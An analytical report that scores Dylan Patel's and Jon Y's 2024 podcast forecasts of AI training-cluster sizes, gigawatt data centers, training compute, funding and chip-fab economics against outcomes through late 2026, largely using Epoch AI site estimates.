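# Dylan Patel and Jon Y's 2024 forecasts of gigawatt AI clusters, and what happened

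## Who made the forecasts, and how can they be checked?

Companies train large AI models on clusters, which are sets of AI chips networked to work together on one training run. A cluster may fill one site or span several. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, and in 2024 the largest clusters held about 100,000 of them. Patel and Nishball (2024) estimated in *100,000 H100 Clusters* that the servers for one such cluster would cost more than $4 billion and that the cluster would need about 150 megawatts (MW) of power, five times as much as El Capitan, the largest supercomputer at an American national laboratory. AI models had tended to improve when trained with more computing power, so the companies wanted even larger clusters. Building them depended on getting enough chips and electricity, and on finding someone willing to pay for both.

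Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Dylan Patel (no relation) and Jon Y in *@Asianometry & Dylan Patel* (2024), an episode of his Dwarkesh Podcast released on 2 October 2024 and lasting a little over two hours. Dylan Patel runs SemiAnalysis, a newsletter and research firm on AI hardware that then had 14 staff, including former employees of chip-equipment makers, Microsoft and hedge funds. Jon Y, who goes by an initial and covers his face on camera, lives in Taiwan and makes Asianometry, a YouTube channel on semiconductors and Asian business history. Almost every number in the conversation is Dylan Patel's. Jon Y said he could speak only to the semiconductor side and was no expert even there, and he mostly raised doubts and added conditions.

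Patel had unusual access to evidence, but he also sold data to the industry he was forecasting. He said that almost every hyperscaler (a company that runs computing at the largest scale, here Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta) bought his firm's data, as did many chip companies and investors. Patel offered these sales as validation. They are reasonable evidence that the data on existing sites is accurate, because Microsoft would notice if SemiAnalysis miscounted Microsoft's own data centers. They are much weaker evidence for forecasts about 2028, because no customer can yet check them against what happened. SemiAnalysis also does better when the construction boom it tracks is large and its customers expect it to last. *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley*, Brown's profile for The Information, described Patel as a hybrid of media, tech and investing. These interests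 don't make the forecasts wrong, but they are a reason to check whether the errors lean toward too much growth. The host also had a personal connection to Patel, and by 2026 was introducing him on the show as his roommate.

### When the conversation took place

The conversation was recorded some weeks before its release. Patel leaves to take a call from "Colette", evidently Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, and the host jokes that Nvidia is calling to update him on its earnings call, which Patel half denies. When he returns, he reports some talk about margins and about Hopper and Blackwell, then Nvidia's current and next generations of chips. Nvidia had scheduled its quarterly earnings call for 28 August (NVIDIA, 2024), and according to Quartz, Kress explained a change to Blackwell's design on that call.

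A remark about the stock market supports the same date. Patel says that shares in Lumen, a fiber-optic network company, had quadrupled "last month, or this month". Bloomberg's *Lumen Technologies Shares Surge to Best Month Ever Amid AI Frenzy* (2024) recorded a rise from $1.10 to $3.15 over July, and Quartz reported a price of $5 in early August. So the three men probably spoke in the last days of August 2024, or just possibly in early September, and "next year" in the transcript means 2025. This report therefore treats Patel's forecast of a large OpenAI fundraising "late this year or early next year" as made in late August, without knowledge of what happened in September.

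### What the forecasts rested on

Patel based his near-term forecasts on evidence of construction. When the host asked why he thought Microsoft and OpenAI had worked out how to train one model across several data centers, he cited more than $10 billion in contracts with Lumen, Zayo and other fiber companies, and permits that showed digging between particular data centers. From these he inferred that Microsoft was linking five regions.

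Public documents show part of this. In *AI Demand Drives $5 Billion in New Business and Massive Expansion* (2024), Lumen announced $5 billion of new AI-driven business, said another $7 billion was under discussion, and mentioned Microsoft. This shows that the market Patel described was real, but it doesn't establish his figure for Microsoft. Fiber is also ambiguous evidence, because links between data centers carry ordinary cloud traffic as well as training data, and a company can lay them before it knows how to use them for training. As Patel explained in print a few days later, hyperscalers tend to bury far more fiber than they need because most of the cost is in digging the trench. So although the contracts are good evidence of what Microsoft intended, they are rather poor evidence of its ability to carry that out.

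SemiAnalysis also estimated how many chips of each kind every company was making per quarter, and tracked the servers, components and cables used with them. This supply chain begins in a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Each generation of manufacturing is called a process node and has a name such as 7 nm or, at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, N3 or N2; a smaller number means a newer generation. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the chip and supplies data fast enough for it to work properly. A shortage at any of these points can delay a cluster even if its building is ready.

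A company that has put up a data center's shell has made only a small part of its capital expenditure (capex), the spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. Patel estimated that a cluster's lifetime cost is about 80% servers, 10% data center and 10% power. He said "The money's not there" when the host assumed that planned sites must have funding.

Permits and orders reach perhaps two or three years ahead. Beyond that, Patel extrapolated. He told the host to "draw the line," meaning to suppose that if the largest cluster's computing capacity grows tenfold in one year, it will do so again, and then again. Such growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount. The method has a decent record in computing, where Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, held for decades. But it can't show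 when money or electricity will run short. Jon Y raised a similar objection to enthusiasts who were predicting the quality of OpenAI's next model, GPT-5, from a chart with three points.

### The written version

SemiAnalysis published the written case, *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros 2024), on 4 September 2024. It reported clusters of 100,000 GPUs that year and clusters of more than 300,000 planned for 2025. It argued that single sites were reaching their limits because a developer could not get enough power, permits and finished buildings in one place, so the next clusters would have to join several campuses. Google was furthest along. It had already trained its Gemini 1 Ultra model across multiple data centers, and its three campuses around Columbus, Ohio, would total 1 gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, by the end of 2025.

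Training one model across several campuses is hard because the chips usually have to synchronize at every step. The usual method gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different slice of the data. Each group computes an update, and the groups average their updates and apply the result to every copy before starting the next step. Each step lasts until the slowest chip finishes, so one chip running 10% slow makes the whole run 10% slow. Distance adds to the wait, since a signal takes about 43 milliseconds to cross the United States and return through fiber. Patel and colleagues expected developers to synchronize often within a campus, less often within a region and less often still between regions, or to let each site train independently for a while and merge its results later. Under their bandwidth assumptions, the transfer itself looked manageable. A model of 100 trillion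 parameters takes up 400 terabytes, which a link of 5 petabits per second would move in 0.64 seconds.

The software was the weaker part. Every leading model up to then had been trained in lockstep, and they conceded that merging separately trained copies of a very large model was an unsolved problem, though they trusted OpenAI to solve it. In the conversation, Patel was firm that training across sites would work. When the host asked whether it would waste 20% or 50% of the computing, he said "you need the secrets" to answer that.

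### From chips to power

The standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024 was Nvidia's H100. It draws 700 watts, but Patel's rule of thumb is 1,200 to 1,400 watts per chip, including the equipment around it. Patel and Nishball had itemized the higher figure in June 2024: 700 watts for the chip, about 575 for its share of the server's processors, network cards and power supplies, and roughly 10% more for storage, switches and the rest of the cluster. At about 1,400 watts each, 100,000 H100s need about 140 MW, which Patel and Nishball rounded up to 150.

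That sum covers only IT power, the electrical capacity available to a data center's computing hardware. Facility power, which includes cooling and other overhead, is typically 20 to 50% higher, but the gap varies widely between sites. Patel said that a hyperscaler's best sites deliver 90% or more of their power to the hardware, while a converted cryptocurrency mine in Texas with 300 MW of generation would get only 180 to 200 MW to its chips.

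For Nvidia's next chip, the GB200, Patel gave 1,200 watts for the GPU and about 2,000 watts all-in, so 500,000 of them would draw "like a gigawatt". He did not break down the 2,000-watt figure, but he seems to have calculated it the same way as the H100 figure, so it probably means IT power. Nvidia sells the GB200 as a module holding two GPUs, and the arithmetic works only if Patel was counting single GPUs. He also estimated that each new chip was two to three times as fast as an H100. Because chips differ in speed, the other common unit is the H100-equivalent, which measures computing capacity by the peak performance of one H100.

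| | 100,000 H100s | 500,000 GB200s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 70 MW | 600 MW |
| IT power | 120–140 MW | about 1,000 MW |
| Facility power | about 145–210 MW | about 1,200–1,500 MW |
| H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 1–1.5 million |

The size of a training run has its own unit, the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation. A run of 1e27 FLOP takes 10 to the power 27 of them in total. Patel and Nishball estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 2.15e25 FLOP, on about 20,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has a peak rate of 198e18 FLOP per second when it calculates with 8-bit numbers, and developers were getting at most 35% of the peak. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, that gives

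198e18 × 0.35 × 8.64e6 ≈ 6e26 FLOP,

about 28 times GPT-4. With 16-bit numbers the peak halves and the usable share rises to 40%, and the same cluster delivers about 3.4e26. Patel's forecasts in FLOP carry one more complication. He thought it foolish to count only the main training run on existing data, and his figure for the end of the decade also includes later rounds of training, the computing that generates synthetic training data, and some of the computing a finished model uses to answer. A count of the main run alone would hold him to something he did not predict.

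### How to score a forecast

Suppose a company runs three campuses several miles apart, connected by fiber, each drawing 350 MW from the grid. Their combined facility power is 1,050 MW. With 30% overhead, that leaves about 810 MW of IT power, enough for about 400,000 of the newer chips, or a million H100-equivalents if each chip is worth 2.5 H100s. A forecast of a gigawatt cluster would be correct if it meant the combined facility power, but too high if it meant IT power. If it meant a single site, it would be too high by a factor of three or four. The campuses would also meet a forecast of a million H100-equivalents but fall short of one of 500,000 chips.

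Many of these choices follow from Patel's own wording. He complained about a "definition game" over who had the largest cluster, and admitted that he used the word loosely once several sites were involved. When he said one site, only one campus should count, but it can include several buildings, since Patel and Nishball noted that no single data-center building could then take a new 150 MW deployment. When he allowed for linked sites, they count if their owner can run one training job across them. The total of everything a company owns is not a cluster. Forecasts of chip counts should be checked against actual chip counts, and forecasts in H100-equivalents against actual H100-equivalents. A power figure that Patel calculated from chips is IT power. Where he said only "gigawatt" of a site, either measure of power is fair, and anyone checking the forecast should state whether the verdict depends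 on which one they use.

Checking a forecast also requires deciding when a cluster counts as online. Companies announce sites years ahead and open them in stages, so a press release may describe a gigawatt campus when only one hall is finished. If Patel said that a cluster would be online by a certain year, only the capacity with chips running by 31 December of that year counts. Permits, signed contracts and empty buildings are worth recording separately because they show that the plan was real.

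Some claims in the transcript sound like predictions but describe the present. Patel said that clusters of 100,000 H100s already existed, for example, which isn't evidence of foresight even if he was right. Other claims are conditional forecasts, including most of what he said about China. He thought that China, given its access to foreign chips and despite export controls (US and allied rules limiting the sale to China of advanced chips and of the machines that make them), could match any single American lab if its government decided to pool its computing. If the government never does, the outcome can't directly confirm or refute him, and one can check only whether the chips and power were there to pool. Jon Y's doubts were also conditional. He thought the build-out would stall unless revenue arrived and GPT-5 impressed people, so his forecast can be judged only after establishing whether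 those conditions were met.

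## Did training clusters reach the sizes Patel named?

Patel's forecasts for the next two years were mostly right about size, but clusters reached his main figure for 2025 about six months late. He told the host that the biggest cluster would have 100,000 GPUs in 2024 and 300,000 to 500,000 in 2025, or 700,000 at most. Because the newer chips were faster, he expected the 2025 cluster to equal a million H100s by the end of the year. For 2026 he forecast a single one-gigawatt site within a larger Microsoft network.

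Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, has the most detailed public record for checking these figures. It estimates each site's capacity from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and counts buildings as one site if they share an owner or operator and are close together, usually within 10 km. A site's owner may split the chips between several jobs instead of using them as one cluster, so each estimate is an upper limit on the capacity of any cluster housed entirely at that site.

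### 2024 and 2025

Patel's figure for 2024 was correct, but it was hardly a forecast, since Colossus 1, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, reached 100,000 H100-equivalents on 2 September 2024, within days of the conversation. No site passed it until February 2025. Patel also said that OpenAI already had a cluster of 100,000 in Arizona. That looks premature, because Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's site at Goodyear, Arizona, had about 58,000 H100-equivalents in January 2025. Epoch expects such estimates to be within a factor of 1.5 of the true value 80% of the time, which puts the top of the range at about 87,000.

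At the end of 2025 the largest site was the one Amazon had built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 470,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Patel's million. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026), the head of Amazon's cloud business said in October 2025 that the site was running about 500,000 Trainium2 chips, which Amazon designs itself. Four more buildings opened in December, which would bring the total above 700,000. Amazon exceeded Patel's chip count but fell far short of the computing power he expected, because a Trainium2 has only about 0.6 times the peak performance of an H100, and he was assuming Nvidia GPUs two to three times as fast as an H100. The largest site with Nvidia's new chips, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, had 388,000 H100-equivalents, or about 150,000 GPUs.

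Patel's forecast allowed for several linked sites, so their combined capacity also matters. At the end of 2025, the sites that Epoch AI tracked held about 810,000 H100-equivalents for Microsoft and about 680,000 at Amazon's sites for Anthropic. OpenAI probably used the Microsoft sites that held about 730,000 of the 810,000. It also used a site at Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the chips, which added 255,000 and brought the total close to a million. These sums may be too low, because the tracked sites held only about a quarter of the world's AI computing in early 2026. However, OpenAI shared some of the sites with Microsoft, and separate sites do not necessarily form one cluster. Patel's figure of a million was a fair estimate of the computing available to OpenAI, but about twice the size of the largest single site.

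Six months later a single site, Colossus 2, matched his forecast in almost every detail. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) uses chip counts from a pre-IPO filing by SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. The filing lists 110,000 GB200s, 110,000 GB300s, and an expansion of at least 220,000 more GB300s. Epoch AI estimates that all of these were running by 15 June 2026. That makes 440,000 GPUs, equivalent to 1.1 million H100s, with 946 MW of IT power.

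The same filing supports Patel's conversions. The first 110,000 GB200s count as 278,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 each, and Patel had said two to three. SpaceX put the power of the GB200 servers at about 210 MW, and Epoch AI estimated IT power at that stage at 239 MW. That is 1,900 to 2,200 watts per GPU, compared with Patel's figure of 2,000.

Patel's forecast of tenfold annual growth was less accurate than his conversions. It would have taken the largest cluster from 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to a million in 2025 and ten million in 2026. In late November 2026 the largest site, Colossus 2, had 1.475 million. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. This rate is uncertain because it rests on only ten data points, but when Epoch AI reran the calculation 1,000 times with random errors added, 90% of the results fell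 between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold, well below tenfold.

Patel gave a second rate a moment later, with cluster size growing three- to sevenfold a year while the world's total computing output grew ten- to thirtyfold. If "cluster size" meant computing capacity, actual growth was at the bottom of his range. If it meant the number of chips, which seems more likely given his figures for 2025, faster chips would bring the total growth back to tenfold or more.

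Evidence from construction sites gave a more accurate forecast than the straight line. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, published in November 2025, projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which was within about 5% of Epoch's later estimate.

### The gigawatt site

Patel said "One gigawatt, one site in 2026", and by November two sites had reached that size. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest sites and for Microsoft's site in Wisconsin.

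| Site | Owner of the chips | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents, late November 2026 | IT power, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 278,000 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 471,000 | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 255,000 | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| Prometheus | Meta | 92,000 | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 388,000 | 769,000 | 636 MW |
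| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 0 | 446,000 | 369 MW |

New Carlisle was probably the first to pass a gigawatt, measured by either facility power or IT power. In March 2026 it had 910 MW of IT power, or about 1.1 GW of facility power after adding the 20% that Epoch AI usually allows for overhead at Amazon's sites. Its IT power alone passed a gigawatt in October, when two more buildings brought it to 1,037 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed New Carlisle first on 6 November, with Colossus 2 second at 946 MW. By the end of the month Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW.

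It is uncertain which site reached a gigawatt first. Epoch AI reports that about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle's estimated 1,037 MW could easily be anything from 740 to 1,450 MW. Epoch also dated the October increase using a rule of thumb for how long a building takes to open after its roof is finished. The estimate for Colossus 2 has firmer evidence behind it because SpaceX disclosed the chips. Still, both estimates would have to be wrong by a large margin for no site to have reached a gigawatt by December 2026.

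Patel named the wrong owner, though. He expected the gigawatt site to be Microsoft's, but Microsoft's largest is Fairwater Atlanta, at 636 MW, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) projects no further growth there. Microsoft plans more capacity in Wisconsin, where Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) projects 737 MW in February 2027 and 2,263 MW in 2028. Microsoft will probably get its gigawatt site two years after the date Patel gave.

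He was also right that American companies were not building toward a single site of 10 GW for 2027 or 2028. Wisconsin's 2,263 MW is the largest plan that Epoch AI tracks, though Epoch AI counts only projects on which construction has started. Stargate, a $500 billion data-center venture led by OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese company SoftBank and the investment firm MGX, does aim for 10 GW by the end of 2028, but that is the total for all its sites, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Expands Stargate With Five New Data Centers Across the US*. Patel had said that companies would link many data centers instead of building one enormous one, and Stargate is at least spread out as he expected.

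### Training across distant sites

Patel had inferred from fiber contracts and permits that Microsoft was linking five regions, and Microsoft later confirmed the general plan. In *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* (November 2025), the company said that a dedicated network directly connected its Atlanta and Wisconsin sites and that other sites would join later. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the two sites are about 700 miles apart and that Microsoft had installed more than 120,000 miles of fiber-optic cable. A signal needs at least 11 milliseconds to travel 700 miles through fiber and back, about a quarter of the time for a round trip across the country.

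The announcement came well before both sites were operating. Atlanta had begun operating in October 2025, but Epoch AI dates the opening of the first Wisconsin building to 16 April 2026. Together the two sites now have 1,005 MW of IT power, or perhaps 1.2 to 1.4 GW of facility power. Patel had said the five regions would be "easily north of 2-3 gigawatts" in 2026, and the network Microsoft has described is about half that size.

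A looser count favors Patel. The places he named included Wisconsin, Arizona, a Texas site involving Oracle and the developer Crusoe, which is Abilene, and old cryptocurrency mines in Texas that the cloud company CoreWeave was converting. Atlanta, Wisconsin, Goodyear and Abilene together have about 2,030 MW of IT power, not counting the converted mines. So Patel correctly identified where OpenAI's computing would be and roughly how much it would have. But Microsoft's account of the network covers its Fairwater sites, which don't include Abilene.

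It is less clear whether anyone uses such links to train the best models. Google had trained Gemini 1 Ultra across several data centers before Patel spoke, and when OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, its researchers said they had trained it across several data centers at once. Neither example shows that the method works over 700 miles, because the companies did not give the distances. There is also some evidence against such use. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Goodyear* (2026) reports that Microsoft indicated it trained its own model, MAI-Thinking-1, at Goodyear, a 202 MW site. Epoch AI also wrote in 2026 that clusters spanning several campuses were uncommon and that companies had demonstrated them below the scale of the largest sites.

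Epoch AI has also studied a hypothetical 10 GW training run spread over about two dozen sites and connected by thousands of kilometers of network, and concluded that it would be feasible. This finding supports Patel's belief that distance is a solvable problem, but a design study can't show how much computing a real run would waste, a question Patel declined to answer in 2024.

Companies may also have had less need to link sites than he thought. SpaceXAI got nearly a gigawatt at Colossus 2 within 16 months of clearing the land, with help from gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. The limit on a single site was much looser than SemiAnalysis had assumed, at least for a company willing to generate its own electricity.

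### The cluster in the Gulf

Patel also made a smaller claim, that a cluster of 100,000 GB200s was "going up" in the Middle East. He said it was for G42, a data-center company in the United Arab Emirates, and that Microsoft would run it for security reasons. The closest match is Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips there, but the user is OpenAI, and builders began clearing the land only in June 2025.

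Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) showed no capacity in operation on 18 November 2026. It estimated that the first 200 MW would start on 1 December, with 253,000 H100-equivalents, or almost exactly 100,000 GB200s. That date is weakly supported, because the latest satellite image behind it was a year old and Epoch AI based it partly on progress at a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, that was more than a year late. If Patel meant this project, he had the size right but spoke as if construction were under way almost a year before it began.

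### A training run of 1e30 FLOP

Patel's boldest forecast was that a training run of 1e30 FLOP was "very possible in 2028 or 2029". That would be about 50,000 times the roughly 2e25 FLOP used to train GPT-4. The host called the increase six orders of magnitude, but it is a little under five. The episode's description gives a lower figure of 10,000 times GPT-4, or 2e29 FLOP.

The largest site today could not come close. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. If developers get 40% of that, the 1.475 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 would deliver in 100 days

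989e12 × 0.4 × 1.475e6 × 8.64e6 ≈ 5e27 FLOP.

That is 200 times too little. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) projects 5.1 million H100-equivalents on 1,750 MW at the end of 2028, the largest capacity Epoch AI projects for any single site that year. Over 100 days, the site would deliver about 1.7e28 FLOP, still nearly 60 times too little. To reach 1e30 FLOP in 100 days at the same rate per chip, a developer would need about 290 million H100-equivalents. By Epoch AI's count, manufacturers had sold 20 million through the end of 2025.

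Besides a run of this kind, Patel's figure covers later training, synthetic data and some of the model's own searching for answers. When the host reacted to the number, Patel added that pre-training, the main run on existing data, would probably not reach 1e30 by itself. He also expected companies to keep using their older clusters alongside the new ones. Counting all of this is reasonable because developers do use computing power for it, but it makes the forecast much easier to meet.

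A generous version of this count assumes that the work lasts a whole year instead of 100 days and uses 8-bit numbers throughout, which doubles the peak rate. It still assumes 40% use of the peak. The last row of the table covers a hypothetical case in which Stargate reaches its full 10 GW with chips as efficient as those planned for New Mexico.

| Computing capacity | 100 days, 16-bit | One year, 8-bit |
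|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, late November 2026 (1.475 million H100-equivalents) | 5e27 | 3.7e28 |
| Stargate New Mexico, end of 2028 (5.1 million) | 1.7e28 | 1.3e29 |
| 10 GW of similar chips (29 million) | 1.0e29 | 7.3e29 |

Even the last figure is slightly below 1e30, and it assumes OpenAI would devote every chip to one model for a year, leaving none for its customers. The assumption about chips is also too optimistic, because Abilene gets less than half as much computing per megawatt as Epoch AI expects in New Mexico. Patel's wider definition closes most of the gap in theory, but only for 2029, since neither the New Mexico site nor the full 10 GW is due before the end of 2028. A total of 1e29 or somewhat more looks much more likely.

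Projections for 2028 can change substantially. On 30 October, Epoch AI cut the projected capacity of a site at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents (*AI data centers updates*, 2026). Companies could also begin new sites that open before 2029. But on present plans, growth from Colossus 2 to New Mexico would be only about 1.8 times a year, slower than the recent trend and far below tenfold.

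Epoch AI published its own forecast in August 2024, probably the same month as the conversation. It expected campuses of 1 to 5 GW by 2030 and thought a training run of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by then. Patel correctly predicted that the first gigawatt site would arrive in 2026. His figure of 1e30 FLOP was five times Epoch AI's and was forecast for a year or two earlier, although he was counting more kinds of computing.

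## Did the money arrive, and could the chip factories keep up?

The money arrived, mostly in larger amounts than Patel predicted, though OpenAI's came about a year late. Chip factories became the main limit on growth in 2026, roughly when he said they would.

The two guests disagreed about what the spending depended on. When the host asked how much revenue the AI industry needed by 2025 to keep growing, Patel said it didn't matter, because revenue comes long after the spending. A company pays for a cluster, trains a model on it, releases the model months later and earns most of the revenue a year or two after that. So revenue in 2025 and 2026 only had to justify the roughly $10 billion spent on OpenAI's cluster in 2023 and early 2024. Investors would pay for the next cluster based on their expectations for the next model.

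Patel thought the big technology companies also had a defensive motive, since building too little could lose them their whole business, while building too much would only waste money. He compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is safer to believe in God because wrongly disbelieving is so much worse than wrongly believing.

Jon Y thought revenue mattered, partly because it would affect chip supply. He was confident about supply through 2025, but said that for 2026 and 2027 chipmakers had to be convinced that AI was where the money was, which meant seeing money by 2024 or 2025. AI would have to become an opportunity as big as smartphones, and the host offered Apple's revenue of about $200 billion as a yardstick. Jon Y also said that if GPT-5 didn't amaze people, "this is all void." Patel accepted that the boom couldn't last without money coming in somewhere, so their disagreement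 was about how long investors and chipmakers would wait for it.

### GPT-5 and the revenue that followed

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and it disappointed many people. It was much better than GPT-4, but most of the improvement had already come from several models released in between. OpenAI also removed older models from ChatGPT, but so many people complained that it restored one for paying users within days.

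*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that capex by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta still rose, reaching more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. Jon Y's forecast was right only if GPT-5 counts as a triumph, and few people saw it as one.

But confidence did falter for a time. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview with the same host, Patel recalled that OpenAI had signed enormous computing contracts in 2025 without the money to pay for them. Shares in Oracle and CoreWeave fell, and suppliers refused to sign further deals with OpenAI for about four months, until it had raised the money. By his account, then, a customer's ability to pay mattered more than he had allowed in 2024.

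Revenue then grew quickly. Fortune (2024) cited a report that OpenAI took in $300 million in August 2024, the month of the conversation, and expected $11.6 billion in 2025. That projection was about 6% of the smartphone yardstick. By March 2026, OpenAI was taking in $2 billion a month (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic was growing even faster. Patel estimated that its annualized revenue rose by $10 billion in January and February 2026, to about $20 billion. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an interview later that year, Patel said that Anthropic had begun to make a profit in the second quarter. Most of this revenue came after the date by which Jon Y thought chipmakers had to see it.

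### What OpenAI and xAI raised

Patel said OpenAI could not pay for the clusters planned for 2025 unless it raised $50 billion to $100 billion, and he expected it to do so in late 2024 or early 2025.

| Announced | Amount | Valuation | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | |
| 31 March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | $30 billion due in December 2025, if OpenAI became for-profit |
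| 31 March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | $35 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technical milestone |

OpenAI announced the second round in *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025). The round brought the total since the conversation to $46.6 billion, just below Patel's range, but most of that money was only promised. According to Reuters' *OpenAI to raise $40 billion in SoftBank-led round to boost AI efforts*, SoftBank would pay $10 billion in April and the other $30 billion in December.

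OpenAI passed $100 billion only in 2026. It announced the first $110 billion of the third round on 27 February (investingLive, 2026). The conditional $35 billion is part of Amazon's share, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Without it, the $122 billion round still comes to $87 billion, well inside Patel's range. Patel was right about the scale, but the money arrived about a year later than he forecast.

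Patel was wrong that the 2025 clusters depended on this money. OpenAI had access to about a million H100-equivalents at the end of that year because Microsoft and Oracle had bought the chips and were renting them out. Patel had described this arrangement himself, saying that Microsoft was taking on "immense credit risk" for OpenAI and could afford it for another year.

He correctly forecast that xAI could easily raise more than $30 billion, though he gave no date. The company raised $6 billion in December 2024, $10 billion in mid-2025 (half of it debt), and $20 billion in January 2026.

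Patel also expected private investment in AI to grow much larger than the $55 to 60 billion he estimated had been invested by that point in 2024, because investors had put about $150 billion a year into the dot-com boom. In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone announced funding rounds worth $152 billion, although part of that was conditional and a dollar bought more in 1999.

### Capital expenditure and debt

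Patel forecast that Microsoft's direct capex would rise from $50 billion to $80 billion in 2025, and that Oracle, CoreWeave and other partners would spend another $30 billion on its behalf. His forecast was close for Microsoft's financial year, which ends in June. Including finance leases, the company spent about $56 billion in the year to June 2024 and $88 billion in the year to June 2025. The total for calendar 2025 was about $118 billion, much more than he forecast.

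The four hyperscalers together spent about $224 billion in 2024, or about $250 billion by Fitzgerald's count, which includes finance leases. They spent about $410 billion in 2025. Fitzgerald's tally of company guidance puts their 2026 spending at $720 to 740 billion: $220 billion at Amazon, $195 to 205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135 to 145 billion at Meta. He thinks they will likely spend $1 trillion in 2027.

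Patel also said that a single company could spend over $100 billion on chips in 2026 and again in 2027. Google comes closest to confirming this. About 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment. At that rate, they would take up roughly $130 billion of its 2026 budget. Patel estimates that networking is 15 to 20% of a cluster's cost, and servers contain much besides AI chips, so Google's spending on chips alone is probably near $100 billion and could be somewhat less. If "chips" means complete servers, the forecast is right for 2026 and likely to be right for 2027, when Google expects to spend significantly more.

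His remark that the boom was "not debt financed yet" was accurate in 2024. He was contrasting the boom with the 1990s, when telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber and many went bankrupt. The hyperscalers had large profits to spend instead, but their combined free cash flow (the cash left from operations after capex) has since fallen from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta.

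Over the full year, the four companies as a group could still cover their construction from earnings, though some borrowed to fill gaps. Other entities will carry more of the debt. Meta is putting up only 20% of the $41 billion cost of data centers in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease them starting in 2028 and 2029. Google had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion in leases that had not started and other obligations. It has to pay these commitments even if demand falls, although they aren't loans.

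In his later 2026 interview, Patel estimated total capex of about $11 trillion from 2024 to 2029, with more than $5 trillion of it borrowed. If he is right, borrowing will fund nearly half of the build-out he had called debt-free. Shareholders are already uneasy. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, found strong demand for AI in the October results. Amazon's shares still fell that week, and Herrera (2026), in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*, linked the fall to the company's spending.

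### Why a new process node needs rich customers

A chipmaker has to develop a process, build a fab and fill it with machines before it can sell any wafers, and each generation costs more than the last. Much of the increase comes from lithography, the step that projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light. Patel estimated that lithography makes up about 30% of an advanced wafer's cost, up from 17% around 2014. An N3 wafer goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, 20 of them on machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which cost $300 million to $400 million each.

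The benefit of each new node has shrunk. Patel said in 2024 that moving from 5 nm to 3 nm packed in about 30% more logic and cut power per transistor by about 20%, while the memory on the chip did not shrink. For many chip designers that isn't worth the higher price, so they stay on an older node. Fewer customers then share the fixed costs, which raises the price again and drives a few more away.

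This is why Jon Y called N2 an economic "monstrosity" that should not exist without the concentrated spending of about five companies. The same pressure had already reduced the number of manufacturers. Companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Hong Kong and Japan had all set up foundries after TSMC showed that making other companies' chips could be a business, but few could afford to keep up.

Patel agreed and argued that AI had made new nodes economical again. He thought phones no longer provided enough demand, because Apple had moved only half of its iPhone volume to 3 nm when that node arrived. AI chips gain more than the 20% from a new node because they use most of their power to move data, and a denser chip can do more of a calculation without sending data elsewhere. A new node also lets a data center do more computing with a fixed supply of power.

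N2 found buyers, so Jon Y's doubt remains untested. But Apple was still the main buyer in 2026. Patel estimated that Apple had most of that year's N2 wafers and would have close to half in 2027. This weakens the case that AI made N2 possible, at least for its first year, although TSMC may have built so much capacity only because it expected AI customers to follow.

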